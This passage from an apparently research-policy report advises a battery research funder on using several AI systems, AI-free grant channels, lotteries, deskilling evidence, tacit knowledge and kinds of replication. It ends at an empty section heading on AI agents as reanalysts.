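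A funder that measures error correlation for itself needs many reliable reference answers. The three leading systems were right about 92% of the time, so each made only about 30 mistakes on 400 questions, and the correlation between their errors could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68. The staff should also compare the systems' errors, not just their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were worth 1.6 independent evaluations, but it based this on how often the models gave the same answer, so it treated agreement on correct answers as a lack of independence.

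### Whether more systems bring more ideas

Much of this evidence comes from questions with a right answer. On open-ended tasks, researchers measure how different the systems' answers are. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people, and based their main comparison on seven models from different developers. One test asks for creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's. But two models' answers were more alike than two people's, with an average distance of 0.459 compared with 0.738. The gap narrowed but didn't close when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers, so similar phrasing can't fully explain it.

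Newer systems seem to be more alike on this test. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Wenger co-wrote, reports results on the test for 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

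*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) disputes this way of measuring similarity. In the paper's tests, the distance between text embeddings matched people's judgments of meaning less well than a sentence-by-sentence comparison did, and it largely failed to reflect how a text was organised. The researchers also compared models on 25 features, from vocabulary to the use of lists. Between 2024 and 2026, models became less similar on 14 of the 21 features that changed significantly.

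But many of those features concern presentation, and a funder gains nothing from getting the same hypothesis as both a list and an essay. Qiu and colleagues found that answers from different models were still nearly as similar in overall meaning as repeated answers from one model. Their results cast doubt on the claim that models are becoming more alike in every respect, but give little reason to expect very different ideas from different models.

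For research ideas, the best guide is still the experiment by Bisht and colleagues, in which taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one added little variety. The number of distinct hypotheses rose by only about a quarter on materials-science papers and a fifth on biology papers, where it went from 2.6 to 3.1. Open-weight models were as prone to convergence as the rest. Tang and Yang likewise found that breadth changed little between agent frameworks. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that AI ideas concentrate on combining existing work, across model families and scientific fields. Using several systems may therefore give the battery funder more ways to combine known electrolytes but no new kind of question.

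### Voting on answers, pooling questions

A vote makes sense when a question has one correct answer, such as whether a published conductivity value comes from a sample of the wrong shape. The staff should still discount agreement. When the nine models in Kohli's study were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through correlation. The staff should also discount agreement between two AI systems when the funder uses the second to repeat an analysis.

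Staff can also easily overcount their observations. If ten systems each compare the same 100 pairs of proposals, the staff have 100 observations, not 1,000. Hossain and colleagues found that treating every vote as a separate observation turned an inconclusive result into a statistically significant one in up to 28% of their comparisons.

Voting does harm when the staff are looking for questions to study. Suppose five independent systems each have a 20% chance of proposing a test of whether the popular coating works at all. At least three will propose it only 6% of the time, so the question is less likely to survive a majority vote than to be proposed by a single system. At least one will propose it 67% of the time. The staff should therefore keep every question that any system proposed, and pay particular attention to those that only one proposed.

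The union gains less than this when the systems are correlated. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) likens pooling ideas from several companies' models to an innovation contest, in which people working in parallel seldom duplicate each other. In Bisht and colleagues' experiment, however, the models duplicated each other a great deal. Most minority proposals may also be weak, since reviewers in Zhong and colleagues' study gave their lowest ratings to AI ideas that had no human counterpart. Specialists should review these proposals without knowing which system produced them or how many systems agreed, and the funder could pay for small trials of those that pass.

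The systems should produce their lists separately. Many products now have several AI agents discuss a task before giving a joint answer. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied such groups writing software, screening job applicants and reviewing scientific papers. Over successive rounds, the agents' scores moved closer together and towards the ends of the scale, and then became harder to shift. Using different companies' models in a group did not prevent this. In the hiring task, a single biased agent influenced the others, and the bias persisted after the experimenters removed that agent. If the funder's systems confer, they could drop the one proposal that questions the coating before any staff see it.

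Disagreement between systems can also show the staff where to send a specialist. In *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026) had ten models score how far each of 31 neuroscience papers supported three hypotheses, and mapped where the models or the papers diverged. The battery staff could do the same with papers on coatings and have specialists read the disputed ones first. They should add a random sample of the undisputed papers, because the models can also agree when they all make the same error.

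The funder could also assign different systems to different laboratories so that the laboratories don't all receive the same advice. In Fazelpour and colleagues' simulation, though, randomly varied advice helped on problems that split into separate parts but failed on problems whose parts interact. Choosing an electrolyte is a problem of the second kind.

### Directing one system at neglected questions

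Since a second system adds so little variety, it may be more efficient to make one system search where researchers do not. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans described a way to do this in 2023. They built a network linking scientists to the materials and properties in their papers, then simulated paths through it to estimate which discoveries researchers were in a position to make. Including the scientists greatly improved predictions of what the field would discover next. The same network could instead be used to find "alien" hypotheses, which looked scientifically promising but which few researchers were in a position to think of. The evidence that such hypotheses are valuable comes largely from calculations and existing data, since the method selects ideas that almost nobody has tried.

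Their system was not a chatbot, and the funder can't get the same result just by asking for unusual ideas. Wenger and Kenett told their models to be as bold and original as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the extra distance probably did not come from better ideas.

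A more specific request is likely to work better. The staff could list the topics that have disappeared from their applications, add directions from an old textbook, and ask the system for three projects on each. They could also give it different reading each time, such as papers on polymers in one session and papers on recycling in another. To test whether varying the reading does more than buying another system, they could borrow the design of *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), which compares ideas from one model given the same papers repeatedly, one model given different papers, and different models given the same papers. If changing the papers varies the ideas as much as changing the model does, the funder can avoid paying for a second system.

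Directing one system doesn't correct shared error, because the system still relies on the same assumptions about the ceramic. It also can't correct a bias against the direction itself. A system that writes poor plans for testing whether the coating fails will keep writing them when the staff ask for more. A second system from an owner with different interests is more useful against such a bias. For example, in Liu and colleagues' political audit, the Chinese models refused most requests about activism in China, while the American models refused fewer than a quarter, so adding an American model to a Chinese one would have helped much more than adding a second Chinese model.

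### What extra systems cost and what they leave open

The subscriptions are likely to cost little compared with a $500,000 grant, but reading the proposals takes a lot of time. If five systems each propose 300 questions, and a specialist spends two minutes on each, reading all 1,500 takes 50 hours. The staff will want software to merge duplicates, but this can delete the distinct proposals they are using several systems to get. Qiu and colleagues show a pair of answers with an embedding similarity of 0.85 that people rated only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. The software should therefore group similar proposals and let a person decide which to merge.

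The staff must also build and maintain the set of reference questions, and repeat the tests when a developer updates its system. Each additional company may see unpublished applications, so the funder needs terms that protect those applications. If the funder can afford only two systems, one leading product and a weaker one that makes different mistakes may be a better choice than two leading products that give similar answers. The staff can test both pairs on their reference questions to find out.

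Adding systems does not reduce data pull, and may strengthen it if staff take five recommendations to study conductivity as five reasons to do so. It also does not prevent loss of expertise. Staff who spend their time comparing AI-drafted agendas practice comparing them, but not working out for themselves what the field needs. A junior chemist who consults three systems about a strangely shaped curve may learn no more than one who consults a single system.

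Adding systems can't get around a restriction that every developer applies. If all the developers limit help with explosives, for example, all five systems may give answers with little detail about how lithium cells catch fire, and the staff could take this to mean that there is little left to study. The combined list contains only what at least one system was able and permitted to propose. For subjects that developers restrict, or on which almost nothing has been published, the funder has to get its proposals from people.

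## Keeping research channels and expertise that do not depend on AI

An AI-free channel excludes AI only at stated steps. A funder of battery research has to choose those steps carefully, because banning AI throughout a project would slow the work a lot and add little. If a chemist thinks of a question unaided and later uses AI to analyse her data, the question is still one that no AI system suggested. Requiring her to analyse the data by hand would make the project longer without making its question more original.

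### Where to leave AI out

| Form of channel | Step without AI | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write their questions before seeing AI output | First list of questions | Convergence, and directional suppression in what a system proposes | People may drop their own questions once they see the AI list |
| People propose and select a share of the grants | Proposal and selection | The same two failures, in the panel's choices as well | Data pull, if applicants still prefer topics with plentiful data |
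| The funder reserves money for data-poor questions | None required | Data pull | Convergence among the reserved projects |
| A lottery chooses among good proposals | Final choice | Convergence in what reviewers prefer | Directions that nobody proposed |
| People do some of the research unaided | Analysis and interpretation | Loss of expertise | A narrow choice of questions |

The reserve for data-poor questions selects projects by topic, so grant holders can use AI if it helps. The staff need a definition of "data-poor" that applicants can't easily stretch. They could, for instance, admit only topics for which no public data set has more than 1,000 comparable measurements. Battery ageing under factory conditions might qualify, but conductivity would not. A successful project may publish enough data to disqualify its topic, so the staff should update the list of eligible topics for each round.

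These channels do little to correct errors that everyone shares. People who work without AI have read the same inflated conductivity values, and they will keep believing them until someone takes a new measurement.

### Writing questions before seeing AI output

The easiest change is to have researchers come up with ideas alone before they use a model. *Timing Matters* (2025) compared people who did this in a writing task with people who used a language model from the start. The ideas of those who started alone were less similar to the model's (0.65 compared with 0.90 on a similarity measure). Those who started alone also wrote more supporting ideas, 5.6 on average compared with 3.9, though with only 60 participants this difference could be due to chance. Their ideas weren't significantly more diverse, so the experiment doesn't show that working alone first produces a wider range. But for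 a funder that already has the model's list, the lower overlap is more useful, because it means people add ideas the list doesn't contain.

How an AI system helps people refine their ideas also affects how diverse those ideas are. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people refined their ideas with a model that either asked them questions or made suggestions. Their ideas became more diverse after the model asked questions. Suggestions narrowed the range when the task was to find uses for an everyday object, but not when it was to invent products. In Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn’t Always Have the Answer* (2026), the management researcher Brian Uzzi draws on a classroom experiment to recommend asking AI how to approach a problem rather than what the answer is.

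The battery funder could ask a dozen specialists to write ten questions each, alone, before anyone generates the AI draft. An AI system could then question them about their assumptions, such as which electrode a proposed coating has to work with, without proposing topics of its own. The staff should keep the original lists. If a specialist withdraws a question after reading the AI draft, the staff should ask why, because a question's absence from the draft is not a good reason to drop it. Questions that several specialists wrote down and no AI system proposed are good candidates for matched-pair tests.

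None of these experiments involved research agendas. Their tasks, such as writing an essay or inventing a product, take about an hour. A battery specialist already has opinions formed over years, so reading an AI-generated list first may influence her less.

### Choosing by lottery

Reviewers can shut out a research direction they consider worth funding by always ranking other proposals above it. Suppose 60 proposals in the AI-free channel are good enough to fund, there is money for eight, and three of the 60 concern recycling. If reviewers rank all three in the middle, none gets a grant. If the staff instead draw eight of the 60 at random, there is a 35% chance that at least one recycling project gets a grant. The funder still excludes bad proposals, but it gives up whatever the reviewers know about which good proposals are better. This loss matters if reviewers can tell which are better,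 but it is small if they mostly favour what is familiar.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for its small research grants of about £10,000 since 2022. Its fellows first check each application for quality. About 60% pass, and a random draw decides which of those get a grant. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applicant numbers have risen by about 70% and that the share of awards going to Asian or Asian British researchers has risen from 11% to 17%.

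The draw itself probably contributed little to this. Asian or Asian British researchers' share of applications rose from 13% to 19% over the same period, so their share of awards stayed two percentage points below their share of applications. According to Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding*, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke analysed earlier rounds and found that random allocation would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography. If the lottery caused the change, it seems to have done so by attracting different applicants, perhaps because they thought their chances had improved. The figures only compare the years before and after the lottery began, so the change could have other causes.

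They also describe the applicants rather than their topics, so they are evidence of demographic, not epistemic, diversity. The Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because it doesn't yet know the long-term research outcomes. The battery funder could easily learn more from its own lottery. Its staff could label the topic of every proposal that passes the quality check, ask reviewers to rank the proposals privately, and compare the projects the draw selects with those the ranking would have selected.

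Rejected applicants were more accepting of a decision made by lottery, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). This could matter for people with unusual ideas, who might otherwise not apply again. *Grantmaking in the AI age*, by SmartyGrants, which sells grant software, lists similar schemes in New Zealand, Germany and Austria, and notes that the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties. Tie-breaking protects much less diversity, because only proposals that are already close to winning enter the draw.

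A lottery also can't select a proposal that nobody submitted. If all 60 applicants took their ideas from AI systems that never suggest recycling, a recycling project would have no chance of being funded. The funder should therefore draw from proposals that people wrote without AI.

### How large the channel should be

How many projects the channel needs depends on how likely each one is to cover a direction the rest of the portfolio neglects. If that chance is 5%, the chance that at least one of n projects covers the direction is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

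| AI-free projects | Annual cost | Chance of covering a given neglected direction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $4 million | 34% |
| 20 | $10 million | 64% |
| 40 | $20 million | 87% |

The 5% is invented, but the staff can estimate their own figure from applications they received before AI came into use. If ten of 200 old applications concerned recycling, 5% is a reasonable guess for that topic, and rarer topics will have lower chances.

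Even if the funder made its whole portfolio AI-free, it would still miss a given direction about one time in eight. So once the staff can name a direction, they should fund it directly. Two recycling grants cost $1 million and make it nearly certain that somebody studies recycling, provided competent people apply. An open channel would need 20 projects, costing $10 million, for a 64% chance of the same result.

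Targeting can also help when the staff have only a rough idea of what is missing. They may suspect that the agenda neglects what happens to a battery after it leaves the laboratory, without knowing whether the gap is in manufacture, ageing or recycling. If restricting a call to those subjects raised each project's chance of covering the missing direction from 5% to 20%, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of eight projects covered it. Eight restricted projects are more likely to cover it than 20 open ones if each restricted project's chance exceeds about 12%.

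But a restricted call excludes directions that the staff haven't thought of, and they can't know how many of those there are. They should use targeted grants for the gaps they have found with matched-pair tests or the list of topics that have disappeared, and keep the open part of the channel for gaps they haven't found. Making the channel larger helps only with the second kind.

The table also assumes that the projects are independent. Suppose instead that each project has a 10% chance of covering any given direction in one half of the neglected directions, and no chance of covering any in the other half because no applicant has the right training. The average chance is still 5%. But the chance that a randomly picked neglected direction is covered would be only 28% with eight projects and 44% with 20, and it could not exceed 50% with any number of projects. The funder would gain more by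 inviting metallurgists and people who run recycling plants to apply than by giving more grants to battery chemists from the same few laboratories.

### How AI gets into an AI-free channel

Telling people not to use AI doesn't reliably stop them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe a pilot study with 39 programmers in which 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. They gave a stricter warning in a second pilot, with 107 people, and about 25% still used AI. The problem went away only when they moved to a platform that let them record participants' screens.

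Grant applicants have more at stake than people doing online tasks, which could make them more careful to avoid AI or more tempted to use it. If five of 20 supposedly AI-free projects came from an AI system and had no chance of covering a neglected direction, the channel's chance of covering it would fall from 64% to 54%. The funder can't record six months of thinking, but it could invite applicants to write their questions in a supervised two-hour session and develop the full proposals at home. It should also make it easy to admit using AI, perhaps by moving applicants who declare it to the ordinary competition, because the threat of disqualification would give them a reason to hide it.

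People also absorb AI's suggestions from what they read. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, cites an analysis of more than two million preprints, which found that scientists who used language models posted up to 60% more manuscripts. A chemist who has never used a chatbot may therefore read many papers whose questions an AI system helped to choose. Nobody knows how strongly this affects the ideas of people who work without AI. The staff could reduce the effect by giving the specialists other starting points, such as notebooks of failed experiments, textbooks from before 2022 or a visit to a factory.

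The selection panel can undo all of this by relying on AI. A busy reviewer with 60 long proposals may ask an AI system to summarize or rank them, and the summary may leave out what was unusual. The funder could limit proposals to two pages, so that a reviewer can read all 60 in about ten hours, and have the panel read them together in one room.

To find out whether the channel is working, the staff can have several AI systems propose questions, then compare the share of AI-free questions that appear in those lists with the share of questions from ordinary applications that do. If both shares are 70%, the channel isn't adding variety. That could be because applicants secretly used AI, or because people and AI systems both think of the obvious questions first, but the money is wasted in either case.

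### Losing a skill through routine AI use

A chemist who can no longer judge a conductivity curve without AI has little to contribute to an AI-free channel, even if she follows its rules. Few people have measured this loss of skill in scientists. Medicine provides better evidence, because doctors repeat the same task many times and record the results.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to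 the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. The doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the later months, or something else may have changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of lost skill in its search of the medical literature.

A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues counted the examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm.

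| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors changed significantly, improving while they had the AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth once they stopped using it were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding figure in the Polish study was 0.69. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths, but the Norwegian result makes a lasting loss as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely.

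Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some patients while they were using AI on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once people return to unaided work. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors can improve over two years for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

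If the loss is temporary, people who learned a skill before AI may need only regular practice to keep it, but this does not apply to people who never learned the skill.

### Never acquiring a skill

Shen and Tamkin, who did their study through an Anthropic fellowship programme, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with an unfamiliar task. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

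The programmers who had AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. They weren't significantly faster on average either, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding mistakes in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with it.

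Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65% and took little longer. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the people who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with.

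The experiment lasted about an hour and tested one kind of programming. The participants did not need to learn Trio for their jobs, and a junior scientist whose career depends on a technique might take more care to learn it. However, Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do a whole task alone to leave people with even less understanding than a chat assistant does.

Other studies had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, unless they had also been on a team for one of two elite contests.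 The study suggests that strong programmers use AI to add to their practice, while others replace practice with it. Both groups can produce the same work with AI, so supervisors can tell them apart only by testing them without it.

That makes loss of expertise hard to see in ordinary records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use show how people apply the skills they already have but reveal little about whether they are forming new ones. It doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, because controlled experiments are small and the large data sets don't measure learning. A funder that tracks only papers and AI usage would also have little evidence of whether researchers are forming new skills.

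### Skills that documents cannot preserve

A later generation may not be able to recover a lost research skill by reading, because some skills depend on *tacit knowledge*, which people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. An example is the feel for when a pressed ceramic is about to crack. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that even the design of nuclear weapons depends on such knowledge. They argued that if all design stopped and the experienced designers died without training successors, a country that wanted the weapons again would in some ways have to reinvent them.

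Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. By early 1943 physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb well. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article, reports that the physicist Eugene Wigner told his colleague Edward Teller that putting a bomb together would be easy once they had the plutonium. An early plan for the laboratory called for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists had assumed, for example, that the military could supply a suitable gun to fire two pieces of uranium together, but no existing gun was fast, small and light enough, so they had to design one.

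The growth of Los Alamos shows that the work was harder than it looked on paper, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was tacit, since the staff could have written much of it down afterwards. The later history is better evidence of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union and Britain both began by trying to reproduce an American design, and MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that both came closer to reinventing it than to copying it. The nearly 50 current and former members of weapons laboratories whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed also described how much they relied on judgement.

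MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence strong but not conclusive, and they add qualifications that apply equally to batteries. Anyone who starts again knows that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is. They can borrow skills from related industries, as a weapons programme could from civilian nuclear power. There may also be an easier route that the original designers overlooked. The battery funder therefore needn't protect every skill. Ceramics factories will keep people who can press and heat powders, even if the funder's laboratories lose them. The funder should look for skills that exist only in the field it funds, such as judging the contact between a sulfide and a metal electrode, and count the people who have them. If only three people have such a skill and all of them are over 60, the funder has an urgent problem.

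### Keeping the skills in use

The simplest way for people to protect a skill they already have is to schedule regular work without AI. A laboratory could have its staff interpret every tenth set of measurements without AI, or interpret all of them before looking at the AI system's answer. The second option takes little extra time, and the disagreements show whether the staff or the AI system tends to be wrong. The colonoscopy studies give some evidence that regular practice helps, but no one has established how much is enough.

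Junior staff need apprenticeships, because practising alone doesn't teach them what an expert would have noticed. An apprentice should be able to watch an experienced person work out why an experiment failed, and ask questions along the way. These occasions are easy to lose, as OpenAI's abandoned office hours suggest. Laboratories that use AI may also have fewer apprentices, since Hao and colleagues found fewer junior researchers on teams that used it. The funder could pay for one junior post on each AI-free project. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that apprentices who do use AI could reasonably be allowed to ask it for explanations, but should find and fix their own errors.

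The funder also needs to test whether people could take over from AI. Once a year, each laboratory could spend a week without it. The staff might plan an experiment, diagnose a faulty cell and judge a set of measured curves, including some that specialists know to be wrong. If five people judge 20 curves each, a fall from 90 correct answers one year to 80 the next is about the smallest the test can distinguish from chance. The funder should also test its own staff by having them draft part of a research agenda without AI. Outside specialists would then compare it with the AI draft without knowing which is which.

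People will prepare for a test they expect, which is fine if they prepare by practising. Laboratories will be less willing to report failures if the funder responds by cutting their grants, so the funder should instead pay for training when a laboratory does badly.

### What the channel costs

Unaided work is often slower. Every programmer with AI in Shen and Tamkin's study finished both exercises in time, but four of the 26 without it did not. The four AI users who had it write all their code finished in 19.5 minutes on average, compared with 23 for the group without AI. In a research project the gap could be much wider, because AI can now do analysis that would take a person days. A funder can limit the delay by excluding AI only from the steps that need to be independent of it, which for most projects means the choice of question.

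Working in the channel may also hurt researchers' careers. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* reports that scientists who use AI publish more and become research leaders nearly a year and a half earlier than those who don't. AI may not be responsible for all of that difference, since ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt it. But a junior researcher would be right to worry about spending four years without it. The funder should compare AI-free projects only with each other when it renews grants, make the grants longer, and let people hold an ordinary grant at the same time.

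The least visible drawback of an AI-free research channel is the discoveries that never happen. Suppose an ordinary project has a 10% chance of finding a usable material and an AI-free project has a 7% chance. A funder that moves eight projects into the channel gives up 0.24 usable materials on average and gets a 34% chance of covering a given neglected direction. If there is only one such direction, the exchange is worthwhile when covering it is worth at least 0.7 of a usable material. If AI improves and the ordinary project's chance rises to 20%, the funder gives up about one usable material on average, and covering the direction has to be worth about three.

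### Whether better AI makes the channel a waste

That arithmetic is the main argument against AI-free research. As AI systems improve, each project done without them gives up more results, and people may have less to offer in return. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, AI-generated product ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to be among the best tenth. Better writing doesn't seem to explain this, because people were no more willing to buy human ideas that AI had rephrased. The AI ideas were less diverse as a set, but better prompts may reduce that problem. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) got the most diverse ideas from a model by having it answer as various ordinary people and reason in steps towards bolder, more distinct ideas. If a funder can get varied ideas by writing a longer prompt, spending $4 million on people seems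 wasteful.

The objection holds for much of the portfolio, since a funder that only wants more variations on a known electrolyte should use AI and prompt it well. But consumers can say within minutes whether they would buy a product, while it may take ten years to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile, so high ratings for product ideas are weak evidence about research agendas. Prompts also can't supply measurements that nobody has made, and asking a model to play a factory worker doesn't give it a factory worker's experience. A prompt may not overcome a developer's restriction or a bias against questioning the popular coating either. The unaided proposals are partly a check on these problems, because without them the funder could compare its AI output only with other AI output.

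Funding for the channel should therefore depend on what it produces. After each round, staff can mix the AI-free questions that no system proposed with questions that only AI systems proposed. Specialists who don't know the source of each question then mark the ones they would fund. If they mark eight of 80 unaided questions, the channel is producing worthwhile questions that the systems miss. If they mark none in three successive rounds, the funder should move most of the money elsewhere, but keep enough unaided work to maintain the skills that exist only in its own field. Once the channel is cut, training people to run it again could take a decade, and would be possible only if someone remained who could teach them.

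## Requiring independent replication

An AI-free channel doesn't correct the inflated conductivity values, so somebody has to measure the material again in a way that doesn't repeat the mistake. This is usually called replication, but the term covers several kinds of check, and the easiest would leave an inflated value unchanged.

### Four ways to check a result

Suppose a laboratory reports that a new ceramic conducts lithium ions twice as well as competing materials. The chemists pressed the ceramic powder into a pellet, passed an alternating current through it, and calculated the conductivity from the pellet's resistance and dimensions. A funder of battery research could pay for any of four checks.

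| Check | What changes | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction (same data, same code) | Who runs the code | Published numbers that the code does not produce | Faulty code, analysis or measurements |
| Reanalysis (same data, new analysis) | Code and analytical choices | Coding mistakes, results that depend on one choice | Faulty measurements |
| Repeating the study with new data | Samples, instruments and people | Chance results, a bad batch, a badly calibrated instrument | Flaws in the shared method |
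| Testing the claim by another method | The kind of measurement | Flaws peculiar to the first method | Assumptions that both methods share |

If the pellet's shape inflated the value, a second laboratory that presses pellets of the same shape will get the same wrong answer. Nuclear magnetic resonance can track how fast lithium ions move without sending a current through a pellet, so the shape matters much less. But it mostly detects movement inside the ceramic's grains, whereas a current also has to cross the boundaries between grains. Two correct measurements can therefore differ, and a specialist has to work out why.

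Reproduction and reanalysis both use the original data, so neither is an independent replication. Even with new data, a replication can catch only the errors that the second laboratory doesn't share. The funder should therefore decide which error it is worried about before choosing a check.

A recent case in chemistry shows how errors can survive for generations when people copy measurements instead of repeating them. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that an AI model's predictions of boiling points repeatedly disagreed with a standard reference database. The theoretical chemist Sebastian Pios assumed that the model was wrong, but he checked the original papers and found mistakes in the database. Some came from inaccurate measurements about a century old that later reference works had copied.

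Passing one check is weak evidence that a result will pass another. SCORE, a research programme funded by the American defence agency DARPA, tested claims from the social and behavioural sciences through reproduction, reanalysis and replication with new data. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit whose researchers helped to lead the programme, reports that about half of the claims reproduced precisely and about three-quarters at least approximately. Only about a third of reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original effect, though most reached the same broad conclusion. About half of the claims held up with new data. The three outcomes were only modestly correlated.

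### How much a second positive result adds

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses about electrolytes, of which 100 are true (a prior probability of 10%). Their experiments detect 80% of true effects (80% power) and give false positives for 5% of the false hypotheses. They will get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 64% of their positive results will be true.

Now other laboratories repeat all 125 positive experiments independently, with the same power and false-positive rate. About 64 of the true results and 2 of the false ones replicate, so the probability that a replicated result is true rises to about 97%. If the replications instead share a flaw with the originals and repeat a false result half the time, 64 true results and about 22 false ones replicate, and the probability rises only to 74%.

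Repeating a flawed experiment more times doesn't solve this. If half of the 45 false results come from a flaw that every copy repeats, the probability that a replicated result is true can't exceed 78%, even if the copies are perfectly sensitive and no matter how many laboratories run them. After one or two successful copies, the funder would learn more from a single measurement by another method than from ten more pellets. Having a second AI system repeat the first one's analysis has the same limitation, because their errors are correlated.

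A failed replication is less decisive than a successful one. In the example, 16 true results and about 43 false ones would fail an independent replication, so a result that fails still has a 27% chance of being true. The staff should pay for another, larger test before dropping a line of research over one failure.

### What large replication projects found

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, spent about four years repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals and published the results in 2015. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, meaning ones that chance alone would seldom produce. Only 36% of the replications did.

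The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology spent eight years trying to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 prominent papers, and completed 50 experiments from 23 of those papers. None of the 53 papers described its experiments fully enough for another laboratory to repeat them without asking for details. Errington and colleagues reported in 2021 that 39 of 97 positive effects had replicated by at least three of five criteria, and that the typical effect was 85% smaller than in the original paper.

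SCORE began in 2019 and published its main results in 2026. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, using either new experiments or existing data that the original researchers had not used. Weighted by paper, 49.3% gave a significant result in the same direction as the original, about 40% showed no significant effect, and nearly 10% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, even though the replications typically had more than twice as many participants or observations.

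True findings can fail to replicate, so these rates don't mean that half of published findings are false. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, 64% of the positive results are true, but only 53% would replicate. A replication may also fail because people or circumstances have changed since the original study. A successful replication doesn't show that the explanation is right, since both studies may share a faulty measure or a hidden cause, as Tyner and colleagues point out.

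The rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most lenient criterion pooled the original and new evidence, so a paper with a strong original result could pass even if the replication was weak. Under the strictest, the original effect had to fall within the replication's margin of error. The battery funder should therefore choose its criterion before the second laboratory starts work. For a conductivity claim, the criterion might be that the new value is within 20% of the old one, because a ceramic that conducts better than its rivals by a statistically significant margin may still not conduct well enough to use.

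### AI agents as reanalysts

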